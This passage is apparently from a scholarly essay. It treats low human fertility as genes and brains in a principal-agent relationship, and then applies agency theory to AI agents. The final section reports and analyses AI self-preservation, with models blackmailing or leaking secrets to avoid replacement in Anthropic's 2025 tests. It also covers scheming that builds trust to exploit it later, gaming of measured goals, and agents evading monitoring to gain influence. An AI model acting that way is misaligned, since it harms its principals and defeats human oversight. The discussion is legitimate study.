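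The timing of the fertility decline doesn't fit this explanation well. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) points out that fertility began to fall in most of Europe and North America between 1880 and 1920, and in France at the start of the nineteenth century. The contraceptive pill arrived only in 1960. Couples who limited their families by abstinence or withdrawal gave up some of the pleasure that selection had attached to sex, so they must have wanted fewer children. An account based on old instructions has to explain that wish too.

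Kaplan and colleagues explain why greater wealth no longer leads to more births by looking at hunter-gatherers, whose wealth was mostly food. A well-fed mother who stopped breastfeeding sooner became pregnant again sooner, so extra food led to extra births without anyone planning it. Parents also adjusted how long they supported each child according to how much the child gained from learning skills. Money doesn't affect ovulation the way food did, but parents still respond to the value of skills, and schooling raises modern wages so much that they keep spending on it. If a couple has 100 to spend on raising children, they can afford five at 20 each, but only two if schooling raises the cost to 50 each.

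The parents' own schooling also delays having children. People study for longer and look harder for a suitable partner, and by the time they try to have children, it is more difficult to conceive. Kaplan and colleagues therefore expect many educated people to have fewer children than they wanted. They concede that their American data are not a definitive test, because they ran some analyses before forming the hypotheses.

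The change may have begun long before wages or schools existed. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) describe suggestive evidence that men in herding societies marry fewer wives than they can afford, so that each child inherits more animals. Herds were an early form of heritable wealth, and men in such societies may have been the first to have fewer descendants than they could have had.

### Whether small families pay off later

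Raw population numbers support the optimistic view that brains serve gene replication. The world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950 and about 8.2 billion in 2024, so a typical human gene now has more than three times as many copies. Human genes have far more copies than they would with no agent at all, because people used their brains to work out how to grow more food and prevent smallpox.

But most of that growth came from falling death rates, and fertility has fallen sharply. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that world fertility was about 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. South Korea's statistics office reported 0.75 for 2024. If that rate lasted, each generation of Koreans would be little more than a third the size of the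 one before.

A growing population also doesn't show that people are having as many descendants as they could. Selection depends on how versions of a gene spread relative to one another, so a version whose carriers have fewer children than carriers of other versions becomes rarer even while the population grows.

Those who doubt that brains act against gene replication can reply that births are the wrong thing to count. Mace notes in *When not to have another baby* that an animal reproducing at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world, because having more offspring means each one does less well. A parent with two children who each have three has six grandchildren, while a parent with five children who each have one has only five. Collins adds in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that the investment in each child must eventually produce more children, because wealth alone gives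 a family no evolutionary benefit.

A similar trade-off existed in the past. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* followed three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, using registers that the clergy had to keep by law. Among landless families, each additional child added less to the mother's long-term reproductive success, because fewer of her children survived to have children themselves. Landowning families did not show this diminishing return.

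According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, many early attempts to explain modern low fertility used theory alone to examine whether having fewer children could leave people with more descendants in the long run. Kaplan, Lancaster, John Bock and Sara Johnson tested the idea in 1995 with data from 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. If it were right, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren, but they did not. The children of men with smaller families were better educated and better paid, but this did not give those men more grandchildren.

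Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) thought the Albuquerque sample might be biased, partly because it included only men. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, they traced the registered descendants, up to 2009, of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929.

Children from small families did fare better socially. Those from families with seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families with one or two, after the researchers allowed for the parents' social position and several other differences. They were also less likely to go to university and had lower incomes. Part of the small-family advantage lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren.

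Having fewer children did not lead to more descendants. Children from small families were no more likely to have large families of their own, and neither were their children. The number of grandchildren and great-grandchildren rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, so no intermediate family size produced the most descendants. The cohort's children had 1.8 children each on average. At that rate, someone with five children would have nine grandchildren, and someone with two would have 3.6. Those two children would need to have 4.5 children each to match the larger family.

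Some of the youngest descendants had not finished having children, so Goodman and colleagues also estimated their future births. They weighted each descendant's expected births by relatedness to the original cohort member. For example, two grandchildren with 1.8 expected births each count for 2 × 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.9. The correlation between this measure and the cohort member's number of children was 0.84.

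The educational advantage of a small family was greatest among well-off parents, who could also most easily have afforded more children. Lawson (2010) found a similar pattern in British mothers' views of what children cost. Low-income mothers felt the greatest strain in going from one child to two, but children beyond the second seemed most expensive to relatively wealthy and well-educated mothers. This follows from Kaplan and colleagues' account, because well-off parents can always find more to spend on each child.

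These studies cannot rule out every kind of long-term gain. Unusually healthy or well-connected people may have more children and also give each of them a better start, which would hide a trade-off. *The marginal valuation of fertility* (Jones and Bliege Bird, 2013) says that the trade-offs of having children imply that an intermediate number is best, but that studies of humans have given this little support. Pehlivanoglu (2022) cites research by Lynch on Iceland which, unlike the Swedish study, found that the offspring of more fertile parents did worse.

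Wealth might also protect a family in a disaster that four generations of Swedes never faced, but the disaster would have to be enormous for that protection to offset having fewer children. A family line that grows by half each generation is five times as large after four generations as one that stays the same size. A famine or war would make the two lines equal only if it killed about four-fifths of the larger line and nobody in the smaller one.

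The Swedish measure also leaves out help to relatives. A childless aunt who pays for her nieces' upbringing may increase the number of copies of her genes, since a niece shares on average a quarter of them by descent. Because a child shares half, the aunt would have to make two extra nieces or nephews possible to offset each child she did not have. Some aunts may manage this, but it seems unlikely to explain fertility as low as South Korea's.

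The best current evidence therefore suggests that having a small family does not lead to more descendants, though it does seem to raise descendants' education and income. Parents appear to be pursuing a proximate goal that used to produce grandchildren but no longer does.

### The slow correction

If people who want fewer children leave fewer descendants, and their children partly inherit that preference, the preference should become rarer. Contraception strengthens this selection because it makes the number of children people have depend much more on how many they want. Before contraception, sex usually led to births, so people could reproduce without much wanting a family.

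The speed depends on how far family sizes differ and how strongly they run in families for genetic reasons. Take ten women, of whom two have no children, two have one, four have two and two have three. They average 1.6 children. But the average child among the 16 comes from a family of 2.25, because large families supply more of the next generation and childless women supply none of it. The difference is 0.65. If differences in family size are 10 percent heritable, meaning that genes account for a tenth of the variation, average fertility rises by 0.065 in the next generation. In symbols, the gain is

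*h*²*V*/*m*,

where *h*² is the heritability, *V* the variance in family size and *m* the average.

At that rate, fertility would take nearly eight generations, or about 230 years, to climb from 1.6 to 2.1. With a heritability of 30 percent, it would take less than 80 years. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic variants accounted for about 10 percent of the differences in how many children women have. Twin studies have often given higher figures, so the evidence does not narrow the range much.

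In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page added heritable fertility to a population forecast. The United Nations assumed that fertility would settle around a long-run level in countries that had completed the shift to small families. In Collins and Page's model, it kept rising as people from large families made up more of each generation. They concluded that the world's population would grow larger than the United Nations expected.

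Human reproduction has probably evolved at a noticeable speed before. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues studied church records from the Quebec island of Île aux Coudres and found that women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to about 22 over 140 years. They attributed much of the change to genes. But these women did not have modern contraception or the option of going to university, and the local culture changed slowly.

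In other cases, culture may change too fast for selection to keep up. In 2014, Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled people who adopt lifestyles partly from their parents and partly from others. When the number of lifestyles was fixed, fertility rose because children of large families tended to repeat their parents' choices. But fertility could stay low indefinitely if new lifestyles with few children kept appearing. In the example of the ten women, a new fashion that cut fertility by 0.1 per generation would more than cancel a genetic gain of 0.065.

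The tendency to have many children can also spread without genetic change. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to some 400,000, mainly because they have large families and most of their children stay in the community. If many of the young began to leave, their fertility would probably soon resemble their neighbours'.

Genes that raise fertility in one country or decade may have little effect in another. A gene that makes people marry early, for instance, raises fertility less where married couples wait ten years before having a child. Tropf and colleagues found in 2017 that genetic influences on family size differed considerably between populations and generations, which makes a steady trend over two centuries harder to believe.

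Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, so they could not tell whether selection was changing anything in the Swedish population. They also noticed that having children earlier does not always help a family line. If each generation is 90 percent as large as the last, a line with a new generation every 25 years shrinks to 53 percent of its original size in 150 years, while one with a new generation every 30 years shrinks to 59 percent.

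Selection for the physical ability to conceive may be weakening. *Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that smaller families and the growth of assisted conception may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. If the wish for children grows stronger at the same time, the two trends would partly cancel out.

Natural selection changes who is born later, so it has no effect on the people who choose not to have children. They can act against gene replication for their whole lives, even if the tendency to do so gradually dies out. An employer who kept replacing unsuitable managers would also end up with better ones, but would usually want that to take less than 200 years.

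### Genes as a principal

The argument so far has treated genes as if they had interests. Weber (2005), in *Genes, Causation and Intentionality*, objects to such language. He argues that a computer program is a program only because someone uses it for a purpose, and nobody wrote or uses DNA. His objection applies equally to describing genes as old instructions and to describing them as tyrants. It also means that genes, unlike shareholders, have no wishes that an agent could act against.

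Weber still regards genes as the main replicators in evolution, because a change in DNA can pass to later generations and affect almost any feature of the body. That is enough to support the comparisons of family size above, which require only that some conduct leads to fewer copies of a person's genes than other conduct would. However, Weber's argument removes any suggestion that people owe their genes something.

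The developmental biologist Alfonso Martinez Arias goes further in *The Case Against the Selfish Gene* (Nautilus, 2023), an extract from his book *The Master Builder*. In his view, cells control when DNA is copied and interpret what it contains, so DNA is more like the cell's hardware store than its master. He also asks why genes competing to replicate would build anything as elaborate as a bat's wing when a virus copies itself with far fewer resources. His point about cells usefully corrects the idea that genes are in command. The question about wings is less of a problem for Dawkins, because selection keeps whatever continues to get copied, and an elaborate method can survive alongside a simple one.

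Another objection is that, even if gene replication is the right measure, it gives different answers for different genes in the same body. Trivers's *Genetic conflict within the individual* describes a stretch of mouse chromosome called the t-haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to about 90 percent of his offspring, instead of the usual half, because it disables the sperm that lack it. Males with two copies are sterile. The t-haplotype spreads even though it harms the mice that carry it, and with them most of their other genes.

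A gene within this stretch can spread even if it does more harm than good to the mice. Suppose it raises males' survival by 10 percent and lowers females' by 15 percent. With ordinary inheritance it would disappear, but males pass it to 90 percent of their offspring instead of 50, so their 10 percent gain counts as about 18 percent and outweighs the females' 15 percent loss.

People have a milder version of this conflict. In genomic imprinting, chemical marks made in the egg or sperm affect how active a gene is, depending on which parent it came from. In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, Spurrett uses an example from the biologist David Haig to explain why this could matter. Bob has a half-sibling, Maddy, who shares only his mother. A gene that Bob got from his mother has a 1 in 2 chance of being in Maddy too, while one from his father has no chance.

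If Bob can give Maddy a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1 to himself, the expected gain is 1.5 for his maternal genes, which is more than the cost, and zero for his paternal genes. A gene whose activity did not depend on which parent it came from would have a 1 in 4 chance of being in Maddy. Its expected gain would be 0.75, so selection would not favour the gift. Whether helping Maddy benefits Bob's genes therefore depends on which of his genes are considered.

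Imprinting has visible effects in mice. When researchers made embryos with extra cells whose genetic material came only from males, the mice had larger bodies and smaller brains than normal. Extra cells with material only from females had the opposite effects. The difference in body size fits the theory, since a larger fetus takes more from its mother, and her future offspring by other males would not inherit its father's genes. The difference in brain size is harder to interpret.

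Trivers concludes that "we literally have a paternal self and a maternal self", often in conflict. Spurrett doubts that conflict among genes makes a person inconsistent, though he thinks it could plausibly turn some of the brain's subsystems into proxies for opposing genetic interests. Opposing influences can also produce a compromise. Some of a fetus's genes may increase growth while others reduce it, but the fetus still develops a single body.

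Genetic conflict matters most when behaviour favours one relative over another. It does little to explain small families, because when someone has no children, and does not make up for it by helping relatives, maternal and paternal genes lose alike. Low fertility is thus one of the few kinds of behaviour that work against the replication of nearly all the genes in a body.

### Harm to the genes and harm to the person

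Stanovich's distinction between genes and persons is useful even to people who reject his talk of rebellion. Behavior can be good or bad for a person whether it increases or reduces the number of copies of their genes.

| Conduct or feeling | Usual effect on gene copies | Usual effect on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Eating when hungry | Increases them | Good |
| Choosing not to have children | Reduces them | Often good |
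| Wanting children but starting too late | Reduces them | Bad |
| Becoming addicted to heroin | Reduces them | Bad |
| Staying dissatisfied after a success | Increased them in the past | Bad |

Contraception can benefit a woman by preventing a dangerous pregnancy or letting her finish a degree. It does not always reduce the number of her descendants. Babies born very soon after a sibling are more likely to die, so a mother who uses contraception to space out her births may have more children who survive.

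Addiction is a poor example of an agent enriching itself at its principal's expense, because the agent loses too, while the seller profits. According to Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, drugs can make addicts want them more without making addicts enjoy them more. A closer comparison in business would be a manager whom a swindler has tricked into signing away both the firm's money and his own.

A harm that comes late in life can be serious for a person but have little effect on the replication of his genes. Lung cancer at 68 is a disaster for a smoker, but he has usually had all his children by then. Obesity can make it harder to conceive, but much of the heart disease it contributes to also comes late. Selection acts only weakly on such late harms.

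### Observations that would separate the views

Surveys already help to distinguish rebellion from mismatch. In most European countries, people have said they want about two children on average, which is more than they are having. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from people having fewer children than they want rather than from rejecting parenthood, as Kaplan and colleagues would expect. The minority who say they want no children are more plausible examples of rebellion.

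A stronger test would be to greatly reduce the money and career time that people lose by having children. If Kaplan and colleagues' account is right, births should then rise, especially among people who have delayed them for their education. People who had rejected parenthood on reflection should mostly stay childless. It would also help to know how strongly they had wanted children, because someone who never wanted a baby had no such desire to overcome.

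If the mismatch view is right, changing the cues for food and drugs should work better than persuading people. Someone who eats less when the biscuits are in another room, without having changed their mind about them, is responding to cues as the beetles did. It would be better evidence for Stanovich's view if a person made a considered decision not to eat the biscuits and then left them on the table for years.

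The investment view is right only if small families eventually have more descendants than large ones, either after more generations or after a disaster. Researchers could test this with registers that cover a famine, provided they compared families that were equally rich before having children. Showing only that small families stayed richer would not be enough.

If changes in the activity of imprinted genes made people more generous to their mother's relatives and less generous to their father's, that would be evidence of conflict among genes, and Trivers's two selves would be more than a figure of speech. It would not show that genes want anything. Weber's objection is about what the word "want" means, and more data on mice or Swedish people can't settle that.

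## Whether a more capable agent leaves its principal worse off

Humans have found many more ways than beetles to pursue what they want without reproducing. An employer might conclude from this that a clever agent is riskier than a dull one, and some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers fear the same of machines. Economists' models of agency mostly suggest otherwise. Since 2019, the two sides have argued over whether those models omit the most important dangers.

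### A forecast and an economist's answer

The argument began with *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an AI catastrophe that unfolds slowly. He thought this more likely than the catastrophe many people picture, in which a malicious machine suddenly overpowers its makers.

In the first part of his scenario, machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals it can measure, and other goals fall behind. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because trial and error can't show whether the help was any good. Companies raise profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security, but at no point does everyone agree that something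 has gone wrong.

In the second part, training produces some systems that try to expand their influence. They do well on whatever test people set because this gets them more influence. Later, an automated company might run off with its money, and so many systems might fail together that people could not recover.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) took Christiano to mean that more capable agents would take so much more, and serve so much worse, that their principals would end up with less than before. Hanson thought this conflicted with decades of research on agency. He expected losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work. If an agent does twice as much, the principal loses about twice as much to the agent's divergence from the principal's interests, and the agent earns about twice the rent, but both are still better off.

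According to Hanson, the research shows that agency problems are worse when more is hidden, results are noisier, the parties are more impatient or averse to risk, agents have fewer substitutes, or agents can coordinate more easily. It does not show that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. In most models the agent reasons perfectly, yet its rents are typically modest. Hanson also suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom would do better with abler ministers.

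The project in section 1 supports Hanson. Suppose a more capable agent raises the value of success from 200 to 2,000 without changing its effort or its chances of success. The bonus stays at 50 and the rent at 20, but the principal now keeps 1,560 instead of 120. If the burden of the effort also rises tenfold, the rent rises to 200 and the principal keeps 1,200, which is the proportional growth Hanson describes.

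However, the worst thing the agent can do in that project is to do nothing, so the model's assumptions rule out the kind of harm Christiano fears.

### What agents do with their rents

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson answered Hanson in 2020, after consulting contract theorists and Christiano. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually high rents. Agents could earn ordinary rents and gradually gain more influence over the future than people have. The main loss would come later, when the agents used that influence. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who spends her earnings on a gun and shoots the principal, a harm that isn't part of the agency rent.

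An agent that earns only a modest rent can still end up with most of the wealth if it saves more than its principal. Suppose the principal in the original project keeps 120 a year and spends 115, while the agent earns a rent of 20 and saves all of it. After ten years, the principal has saved 50 and the agent 200. The principal has benefited from the arrangement every year, but the agent has four times as much saved and could outbid the principal for anything scarce.

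Carlier and Davidson also objected that agency models rarely include an agent who understands the situation better than the principal does. An agent who reasons perfectly usually faces a principal who also reasons perfectly, so they argued that the modest rents in these models are weak evidence of what would happen if the agent reasoned much better. Despite an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Hanson's child monarch does have this disadvantage, but it is an analogy, not a result from a model.

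The models are also sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. For example, the rent of 20 in the project disappears if the agent has savings of 20. Carlier and Davidson expected rents to rise if AI made tasks more complex or harder to monitor, and to fall if cheap copies of AI systems competed for the same work. They concluded that existing models could not show how large the rents would be.

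Finally, most models assume that someone will enforce the contract. A child monarch whose ministers command the army can't count on that. Carlier and Davidson suggested studying kings killed by their own protectors as a closer comparison than ordinary employment. But they thought enforcement was a smaller problem than it looks, because people would soon stop using agents they couldn't hold to an agreement.

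That answer works only if people find out while they can still stop delegating. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion artificial employees. By then, people would have nobody else to do the work, and the employees would be powerful enough to prevent them from taking it back.

### When ability makes abuse easier

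The dismissal condition in section 4 is less reassuring than the result for the project. If the agent can gain *g* from abuse and the principal catches it with probability *p*, the job must be worth at least *g*/*p* more than the agent's next best option to deter abuse. A more capable agent might gain more from abuse, hide it better, or both. Either change raises *g*/*p*, which has no upper limit.

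Suppose abuse costs the principal 20 times what the agent gains from it, as when a thief wrecks a machine to sell its copper. The principal can prevent the abuse only by paying the agent enough to make the job worth keeping.

| Agent | Value of honest service | Agent's gain from abuse | Principal's loss from abuse | Chance of discovery | Extra pay needed | What the principal keeps after paying it |
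|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 10 | 200 | 25% | 40 | 60 |
| Abler, as easy to catch | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 25% | 400 | 600 |
| Abler, harder to catch | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.5% | 4,000 | −3,000 |

The abler agent that is easy to catch fits Hanson's expectation, since the principal does ten times as well with it as with the ordinary agent. The abler agent that is harder to catch costs too much to keep honest. A principal who foresees this can hire the ordinary agent instead and keep 60, so it is no worse off for having the harder-to-catch agent among the candidates.

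A principal who wrongly believes that a more capable agent is easy to catch will pay it an extra 400. The agent will abuse its position anyway, and the principal will lose 1,400 overall. If the principal is unsure which kind of more capable agent it faces, it should take the risk only if the chance of getting one that is harder to catch is below 27 percent. Hanson's child monarch therefore gains from more capable ministers as long as the child can judge that chance reasonably well and is free to refuse.

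Refusing to delegate may also put a principal at a disadvantage if its rivals delegate. Carlier and Davidson note that under strong competition, such as in wartime, a principal could benefit from delegating despite a serious risk of disaster, even though humanity as a whole would be worse off.

### When the principal does not know what the agent could do

A principal can't forbid an action because of a danger it has never thought of. Economists use the term "unawareness" for models in which someone does not consider some of the possible actions. Carlier and Davidson took an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. The machine develops a very fast catalyst, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which people would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

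Most agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson doubted that models without this assumption would teach us much. In one of the few such models, an employer doesn't know that a worker can improve short-run results at the expense of the employer's future benefit. The worker does this and the employer suffers, but the model almost assumes that result. Disagreements about AI are mainly about whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action, and a model that assumes they will can't settle that question.

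Hanson disagreed, pointing out that real principals often overlook things. If this explained a large share of real agency problems, he argued, economists would have good reason to model it. He also thought a model could be useful even if its conclusions followed directly from its assumptions, as they do with supply and demand. Since critics can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any field, he thought anyone who believed AI was radically different had to make the case for it.

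One of the pair conceded that scenarios with a sudden, enormous gap in intelligence require far more unawareness than ordinary life does, which counts against them. But a gap that large would also make such unawareness fairly natural, so past experience with human agents is a weak guide to what would happen if one appeared.

Carroll's model in section 3 suggests that Hanson was partly right. In the model, the principal's ignorance of the agent's options is a reason to pay the agent a fixed share of the output. But Carroll's principal knows that it is ignorant, and no hidden action can reduce output below zero.

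If hidden actions can destroy value, the guarantee fails. In the example from section 3, the agent received a third of the output and earned 400 from the action the principal knew about. Suppose it also has a free action that yields 3,000 half the time and destroys 10,000 the other half, and that it doesn't have to pay for losses. The agent will switch, because the new action earns it 500 on average. The principal, who thought it was sure of at least 800, will lose 4,000 on average.

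### What the brain adds

The brain is a real example of an agent that found options its principal had not allowed for, such as contraception. Its principal, natural selection, has no foresight, so it could not withhold decisions from brains on the grounds that they might one day find such options. It also can't take decisions back from a brain during its owner's lifetime.

In Rayo and Robson's example in section 2, an individual whose own information became perfect lost 2.25 units of fitness on average instead of 3. Knowing more made the agent more useful to its principal, even though its wants no longer suited its knowledge.

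People reduced the replication of their genes by adding new options, such as sex without conception, as well as by judging the old ones more accurately. But brains have also helped human genes multiply, as section 7 explained. The example of the brain therefore supports Christiano's worry about agents with new options, but not the claim that a more capable agent always leaves its principal worse off.

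Differences between brains also give natural selection a protection that users of AI may lack, because a desire that ends one family line leaves others intact. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that many firms may use copies of the same AI agent. If the copies all make the same mistake at once, the errors do not average out across the economy.

### Applying the theory to AI agents

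An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks for someone with little supervision. The legal scholar Noam Kolt agrees with Hanson that the gains and the risks grow together, but in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) he doubts that the usual remedies for agency problems will work well on machines. A bonus can't motivate a system that has no use for money. Designers could perhaps make it want money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many of an AI agent's failures would also come from a lack of competence, which no bonus can fix.

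AI agents are also hard to supervise because they can act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. People who use a system because it does a job better than they can will struggle to check its work, as Arrow said of principals who hire specialists. Other AI systems could do the checking, but Kolt warns that they could have the same faults.

An experiment by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, which Kolt cites, comes closer than most to testing whether ability itself causes harm. More capable artificial agents often scored higher on the goal the designers measured and lower on the goal the designers wanted. This is evidence against Hanson's view that ability itself makes no difference, at least when the principal keeps using a flawed measure.

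In the manipulation model in section 3, the effect of a more capable agent on the principal depends heavily on whether the principal adjusts to the agent's skill at manipulation. The agent in that model could do real work and also inflate the measured result, and the best contract gave a surplus of 0.25. Suppose a new agent does ten times as much real work for the same share of measured output. If it also does ten times as much manipulation, the surplus rises to 2.5. A principal who knows how good the new agent is at manipulation can lower the share, and will be worse off than before only if the agent is more than 190 times as good at it as the old one. If the principal instead expects a tenfold increase and sets its terms to keep the whole surplus, it will be worse off if the agent is actually more than 19 times as good at manipulation.

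Most people dislike work, which creates one of the oldest agency problems, but Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could build AI agents with no tendency to shirk. They compare the reward a designer specifies in training to an incomplete contract, since neither can cover every situation. Because designers can't be sure what goal the finished system will pursue, it could be harder to control than an employee who shirks.

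Writers who apply agency theory to AI also disagree about where the problem starts. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, says that differing values are not sufficient for an agency problem between people, because a contract can resolve the conflict if nothing is hidden. He says they are not necessary either, because an agent who wants the same thing as the principal can still do the wrong thing if the two know different facts.

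*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that private information does no harm by itself, because agents whose incentives fully match the principal's will report it truthfully. This is closer to Laffont and Martimort's account in section 1. The disagreement is partly about whether to use the term "agency problem" when loyal agents fail for reasons that incentives can't fix, as could happen with the teams in section 1.

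LaCroix thinks a flawed objective can be enough to cause the problem when the agent is a machine. Unlike people, who bring their own values to a job, a machine gets its objective from designers who can't specify it completely. But the designers could correct the objective before it did much harm if they saw the mistake and stopped the machine in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, warned in 1960 about machines whose actions are too fast and irrevocable for people to intervene.

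A capable AI agent may also serve someone other than its user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties who deal with an agent. Kolt notes that for-profit companies develop the most advanced agents, which could use customers' confidential information for marketing or to train new models. A more capable shopping assistant might find its user more bargains but also steer the user more effectively towards shops that pay the developer.

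Rauba and colleagues apply the theory to what AI researchers call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues a goal its principal doesn't share. They count it as hidden action when a system is already working against its principal and concealing this. A system that behaves well for now, to gain trust it can exploit later, is hiding what kind of agent it is. In the three-agent example, a principal could not learn from such a system's good record whether the risk was above or below 27 percent.

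Rauba and colleagues describe simulated tests, reported by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, in which models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Kolt calls the evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests limited but growing, though the studies he cites for this date from January 2025 or earlier.

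Rauba and colleagues want designers to create incentives that make honesty the better choice for the system. This would require designers to know what the system values, and Hadfield and Koh doubt that they can. Rauba and colleagues admit it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be.

Designers can limit what a system can do without knowing its goals. LaCroix expects AI systems to become harder to align with people's aims as the systems become more general, enter more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts them with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is extremely capable, but it has one narrow task that its designers could state precisely, and few people have conflicting interests in the result. Like the clerk in section 4 who can approve only small payments, such a system can be very good at its job with little opportunity for abuse.
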